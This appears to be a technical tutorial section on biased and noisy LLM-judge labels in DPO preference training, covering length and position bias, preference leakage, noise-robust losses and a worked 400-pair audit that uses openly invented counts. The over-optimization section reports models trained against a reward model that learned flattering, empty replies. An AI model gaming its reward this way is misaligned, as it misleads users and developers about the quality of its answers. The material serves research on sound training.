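Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. One judge makes random mistakes in a quarter of the pairs. Another is always right when the longer response is better, but when the shorter response is better, it still picks the longer one half the time. Both judges are right in 75 percent of pairs.

The random judge's labels favour the longer response 50 percent of the time, which matches people's preferences, but the biased judge's labels favour it 75 percent of the time. With 50,000 pairs, the standard error of the biased judge's share is 0.2 percentage points, so its labels are very strong evidence of a preference for length that people don't have. Four times as many pairs would halve the standard error but leave the share at 75 percent.

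DPO can also exaggerate a learned habit far beyond the training examples. In one test, training on pairs that favoured three section headings over two led a model to write 81.

### Length

Sometimes the developers' own rules introduce the bias. In the CantoneseLLM v2 project, the chosen answer had to be longer than the rejected one, and the trained model often ignored an instruction to reply with a single letter. Cheng and colleagues report that SFT had already lowered the share of answers that followed this instruction from 99 to 70 percent, so the length rule wasn't the only cause.

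A judge can also introduce a length bias without any such rule. Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback and found that its implied rewards were clearly correlated with the length of the chosen responses. Selecting pairs with a large gap in GPT-4's scores did not solve the problem, perhaps because those scores also favour longer responses.

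Developers can adjust the judge's scores for length, or balance the data so that the longer response is chosen about as often as people would choose it. They can also rewrite the responses to similar lengths, as in the Australian legal project.

### Position

LLM judges may favour a response because of its position in the prompt. If a developer always shows the newer model's response first, a judge biased towards the first response will consistently favour the newer model. Shuffling the order turns this bias into random error. The developer can also run the judge twice on each pair, swapping the responses the second time, and discard the labels that change with the order.

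Suppose a judge compares the content of the responses in 80 percent of pairs, choosing correctly in four out of five of those, and picks the first response in the rest. If the order of the responses is shuffled, its overall accuracy is 74 percent, so 10,000 pairs are about as useful as 2,300 correctly labelled ones. Judging each pair in both orders and dropping those with contradictory results leaves 8,000 pairs with 80 percent accuracy, which are about as useful as 2,900 correctly labelled ones. The smaller dataset is better, but it takes twice as many judgements.

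Swapping the order of the two responses does not correct a judge's bias towards length or style, because the biased judge makes the same wrong choice in both orders.

### Preference leakage

A judge may favour text that resembles its own, including text by another model that learned from the judge's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

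To measure the bias for two judges A and B, let $w_{AA}$ be the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and let $\bar{w}_A$ be the average of the win rates that A and B give that student. With the same notation for B, the leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-\bar{w}_A}{\bar{w}_A} + \frac{w_{BB}-\bar{w}_B}{\bar{w}_B}\right).$$

The score is 20 percent if each judge gives its own student 60 percent of the wins and the other judge's student 40 percent. For students based on Mistral-7B, it was 23.6 percent with GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, 16.4 percent with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent with GPT-4o and Llama. The score near zero shows only that GPT-4o and Llama agreed about the students. They could still share a bias, so judges from different companies aren't necessarily independent.

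Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students.

| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's outputs, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| The same kind of model, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
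| A more distant model from the same family | 2.8% |

Much of the effect comes from style. The judges could hardly recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do this identified the right student out of three 82.4 percent of the time. In another test with Gemini 2.0, rewriting answers to neutralize their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

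For preference data, it matters whether the judge writes the responses or only labels them. When the large models only chose between two of the student's responses and the student was trained on those choices with DPO, the leakage score was 5.2 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for SFT on text the large models wrote. This is encouraging for judge-labelled pairs, but many datasets also take chosen responses from models related to the judge, and this experiment doesn't cover that case.

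The simplest precaution is to use an unrelated judge for the labels, and another unrelated one for the final test. Human labels can also help to correct a judge. Li and colleagues collected human-judged pairs in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They then compared two error rates for GPT-4 as the judge:

$$\text{error bias} = \frac{\text{related model wrongly preferred}}{\text{pairs the other model won}} - \frac{\text{other model wrongly preferred}}{\text{pairs the related model won}}$$

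A judge that makes both mistakes equally often scores zero. GPT-4 scored 17.8 points. Changing its instructions gave a similar score, 18.3, and having it reason first lowered the score to 15.6. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a held-out set brought the result down to 7.3. The researchers call these results preliminary.

### Circular rankings

A judge can also contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, looked for such cycles by having Qwen2.5-Max compare the answers of seven models to each question in AlpacaEval. The model judged every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts contradicted each other. On average, 67.96 percent of the answers belonged to a cycle.

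This figure measures how many answers are involved in a contradiction, and the share of individual labels that are wrong can be much smaller. For example, if a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except for calling the best and the worst a tie, all seven count as part of a cycle, although only one of the 21 comparisons is wrong.

Real cycles still waste training data. The three DPO margins in a cycle of A, B and C always add up to zero:

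$$\beta[\rho(A)-\rho(B)] + \beta[\rho(B)-\rho(C)] + \beta[\rho(C)-\rho(A)] = 0$$

If the labels form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no policy can make all three preference margins positive. The loss is lowest when all three are zero, so the model learns nothing from these pairs about which answer is best. A knockout tournament hides the problem because it always produces a winner, but in a cycle the winner depends on which answers are compared first.

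Yu and colleagues removed contradictory cycles of judgements, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They ranked the answers in each cycle by number of wins and dropped the judgements that disagreed with the ranking, which left about 80 percent of the data. Smaller judges trained on the filtered data had 50.5 percent of answers involved in cycles, compared with 64.3 percent for judges trained on all the data. Dropping a random fifth of the data instead had little effect. However, the filtering raised agreement with people only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent. Fewer cycles don't necessarily mean a more accurate judge, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer has none.

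### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If a developer knows roughly what share $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong, the loss function can take this into account. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), a method named cDPO replaces DPO's hard labels with soft ones. Each pair counts mostly as labelled and partly the other way round:

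$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, this loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the implied preference probability is 80 percent. If the margin is larger than that, training on the pair lowers it, so no single label can keep raising the odds.

A related method, rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula as

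$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

If the labels are wrong at random with probability $\epsilon$, the average of this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. The terms for the reversed order cancel, and the remaining terms have the coefficient $(1-\epsilon)^2-\epsilon^2 = 1-2\epsilon$, which is removed by dividing by $1-2\epsilon$. The correction holds only on average, and the division magnifies chance variation. Dividing doubles the loss at $\epsilon = 0.25$ and is impossible at 0.5, where the labels contain no information. The same guide gives 0.05 to 0.2 as a realistic range for most human annotation, slightly below the estimate of about 0.25 for HH.

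These losses help only moderately. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed up to 30 percent of the labels in a safety dataset. cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance, but it was still considerable at the higher error rates. Dr.DPO, which trains for robustness to a range of possible data distributions, did better than either, and the paper's own method did best. Correcting for wrong labels can also hurt performance when few labels are wrong. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that its method generally did worse than the alternatives in that case and improved relative to them as errors became more common.

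Methods designed for random label errors handle systematic errors less well, and can make a biased dataset more harmful. Cho and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the HH dataset after reversing labels according to length, so that the data favoured shorter responses. When they reversed at least 20 percent of the labels, Dr.DPO, one such method, predicted the correct preferences less accurately than ordinary DPO.

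Their own method, GAPO, doesn't assume a particular kind of error. At each training step, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the current batch's average margin, then gives less weight to pairs whose margins drop sharply. When 20 percent of labels were reversed at random, 30.1 percent of labels were wrong in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs, compared with 16.9 percent in the highest-weighted fifth. The weighting is therefore a weak filter, and GAPO takes about twice as long per step as SimPO. In the Mistral experiment with reversed labels, GAPO reached a win rate of 27.8 percent and Dr.DPO reached 27.4 percent, a difference too small to show which is better. GAPO held up better under the length-dependent errors.

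### Filtering by margin

A partly trained policy can help find doubtful labels. If most pairs train it to favour warm answers, a pair with a brisk answer marked as chosen will tend to have a small or negative margin. Ko and colleagues ran one round of DPO on the full dataset, calculated every pair's margin, and kept only the 70 percent with the largest margins for the next round.

In tests with TinyLlama on two human-labelled datasets, with no new pairs added, the filter raised repeated DPO's win rate from 63.0 to 65.4 percent on HH and from 59.6 to 61.0 percent on summaries of Reddit posts. The full method, which also adds pairs, beat cDPO and rDPO on most benchmarks when 20 or 40 percent of UltraFeedback's labels were reversed.

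Qi and colleagues had some success with the opposite rule, keeping only the pairs with the smallest margins. Which rule works better probably depends on how many labels are wrong.

In principle, a margin filter can't remove a bias that is present in most of the dataset, because the policy will have learned it too. In the UltraFeedback experiment, however, the filter weakened the correlation between reward and length. Ko and colleagues suggest that models learn clear preferences first and misleading cues later, so margins from early in training mostly reflect real quality.

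### Over-optimization

Even a fairly accurate rater becomes unreliable when a model is trained to maximize the rater's scores. In one RRHF run, Yuan and colleagues generated candidates from the current policy throughout training. The average reward rose from −1.18 to 0.34, far above the −1.24 that the reward model gave to the responses people had preferred in the dataset, but perplexity under GPT-2 also rose, from 14.34 to 63.78. The model had learned to write friendly but empty replies, full of thanks and offers of further help.

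The researchers then subtracted a penalty for drifting from the initial model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.01\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This brought perplexity down to 19.76, and the reward fell to −0.86. The replies made sense again, and the reward was still better than the −1.03 for PPO and the −0.96 for RRHF with random samples. Even a small coefficient can produce a large penalty because the logarithm adds up over the whole response. If the policy makes each of 120 tokens $e$ times as probable as the initial model did, the penalty is 1.2 points, which equals the drop in reward from 0.34 to −0.86.

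Meta's twelfth character model overfitted to its reward model in a similar way. In both cases, the score alone looked good. The overfitting showed up in measures that training hadn't optimized, which were perplexity for RRHF and real users' behaviour for Meta.

DPO can over-optimize too, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked models during DPO training on machine-labelled pairs. Win rates rose at first, then fell as the models overfitted to the pairs. Testing several checkpoints and keeping the best is therefore a simple safeguard.

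### When both responses become less probable

As those models trained, the probability of the chosen responses kept falling. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. If the log-ratio is −20 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one, the margin with $\beta = 0.1$ is 3 and the loss is only 0.05. But the chosen response now has about one 485-millionth of its original probability. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which the pair provides no information about.

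Whether a drop in the chosen response's probability is harmful depends on its size. A method called DPOP prevents the drop with a penalty that reduces the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve the chosen responses' probability, the models did worse than with ordinary DPO. One explanation is that an open question has many equally good answers, so the probability of one particular wording can fall while good answers as a group become more common.

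Chen and colleagues therefore allow a limited decline. They add a penalty to the DPO loss only after the chosen response's log-probability has fallen by more than a budget $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; -\rho(y_c) - \delta\big)$$

With a budget of 10, a log-ratio of −8 adds no penalty and one of −20 adds a penalty of $10\lambda$. Models trained with this penalty beat earlier methods on two benchmarks. But their preference pairs also came from a different procedure, in which an LLM judge compared five candidates one after another, so the result reflects both changes.

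### Repeated rounds and loss of diversity

When a model trains repeatedly on its own best responses, its outputs tend to become more alike. Yuan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the reward scores in their training data fell from 0.66 in the first round to 0.57 in the second and 0.56 in the third. They expected the decline because RRHF teaches the model to produce the best of several responses. If scores are normally distributed, the best of four has a standard deviation 30 percent smaller than a single score has. The actual decline was slower, partly because the two original dataset responses stayed among the candidates in every round.

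Less variety also makes the next round's labels worse, which is another problem with the shrinking quality gap in self-rewarding training. The rater that orders two random responses correctly 72.5 percent of the time would fall to about 63 percent if the spread in quality halved while the rater's errors stayed the same size. Each pair would then carry only a third as much information, according to the formula for random errors.

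Keeping some of the original pairs in the training data helps. Ko and colleagues had TinyLlama write new responses and pair those with the highest and lowest implied rewards. With a fixed total number of pairs, making 30 to 70 percent of them this way worked better than using only old pairs or only new ones. When they kept 70 percent of the old pairs and added increasing numbers of new ones, performance improved until the new pairs numbered twice the original dataset, then dropped slightly at three times. They suspect the drop came from bias in the model's own rewards or a lack of variety in its responses.

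They also calculated the implied rewards from two successive versions of the policy, with a weight of 0.7 on the newer one. A habit that appears in only one version then has less influence on the labels. Moderate weights on the older version worked better than large ones.

### Which pairs should people check?

To correct random errors alone, it is seldom worth paying people to label the pairs that are hardest for the judge, such as those where its choice changes when the order of the responses is reversed. At the earlier price of $1.30 to $1.55 per pair, labelling 2,000 such pairs costs $2,600 to $3,100. Even if people are as accurate on these as on ordinary pairs, their labels are equivalent to about 520 correct ones. The same money buys well over 100,000 machine-labelled pairs at 1.02 to 1.94 cents each, which at 75 percent accuracy are equivalent to more than 30,000 correct labels.

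Human labels are most valuable where the judge is consistently wrong, because more machine labels can't correct those errors. A biased judge can be confident in its wrong choices, so developers can't rely on low confidence to find them. It is more reliable to look for pairs where two unrelated judges disagree, or where the choice matches a known bias, such as preferring a long answer to a short one on a simple question. Subjective questions also deserve more checking than mathematics, because leakage was strongest on them.

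*Skywork-Reward-V2* looked for pairs like those the reward model got wrong and found a large benefit from human checking, which supports this use of people. But the experiment didn't compare these pairs with a random selection of the same size, so it doesn't show how much the choice of pairs contributed.

### A worked audit of 400 pairs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs labelled by one LLM judge and wants to check the labels before training. The developer draws 400 pairs at random and has three people compare the responses in each, in shuffled order and without seeing the judge's label. At the pay rates above, the 1,200 judgements cost $1,560 to $1,860. The counts below are invented for illustration.

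| Majority of people preferred | Pairs | Judge chose the longer one | Judge chose the shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer response | 220 | 198 | 22 |
| The shorter response | 180 | 72 | 108 |

The judge agrees with the majority on 306 pairs, or 76.5 percent, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Some of the disagreements are the people's mistakes. If the majority is right 85 percent of the time and its errors are independent of the judge's, the judge's true accuracy $p$ satisfies

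$$0.765 = 0.85\,p + 0.15\,(1-p),$$

which gives about 88 percent. With random errors, the 10,000 pairs would be worth about 5,700 correct ones.

The judge's errors are biased towards longer responses. When people preferred the shorter response, the judge wrongly chose the longer one in 72 of 180 cases, or 40 percent. When people preferred the longer response, it wrongly chose the shorter one in 22 of 220, or 10 percent. By the calculation Li and colleagues used for related models, the length bias is 30 points, with a standard error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain it. Overall, people preferred the longer response in 55 percent of pairs, while the judge did so in 67.5 percent.

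A simple remedy is to discard some of the pairs in which the longer response won. In the full dataset, the judge chose the longer response about 6,750 times and the shorter one 3,250 times. Keeping all the pairs in which the shorter response won and a random 3,970 of the others leaves 7,220 pairs, of which 55 percent favour the longer response. This removes the overall tilt towards length, but expected agreement with people rises only from 76.5 to 77.7 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss both the problem and the benefit of fixing it.

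People would probably reverse the labels on about 27 percent of the 2,780 discarded pairs. Having people relabel all 2,780 would cost $3,600 to $4,300, which may be worthwhile if the prompts are rare or in a specialist field. After balancing, the judge's estimated error rate is about 10 percent, so the developer could also train with cDPO and set $\epsilon$ to 0.1.

The developer can use the same 400 human labels to check for other biases by sorting the pairs by a different feature, such as bold text or whether the response came from a model related to the judge. Sorting by subject also helps, because a judge may favour long answers in conversation and short ones in mathematics. With only 40 pairs per subject, however, the standard error of the estimated bias would be about 13 points, small enough to detect a bias of 30 points but not one of 10. After another round of training, the developer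 needs a new sample of human labels, because the policy will produce different responses and the judge may make different mistakes on them.
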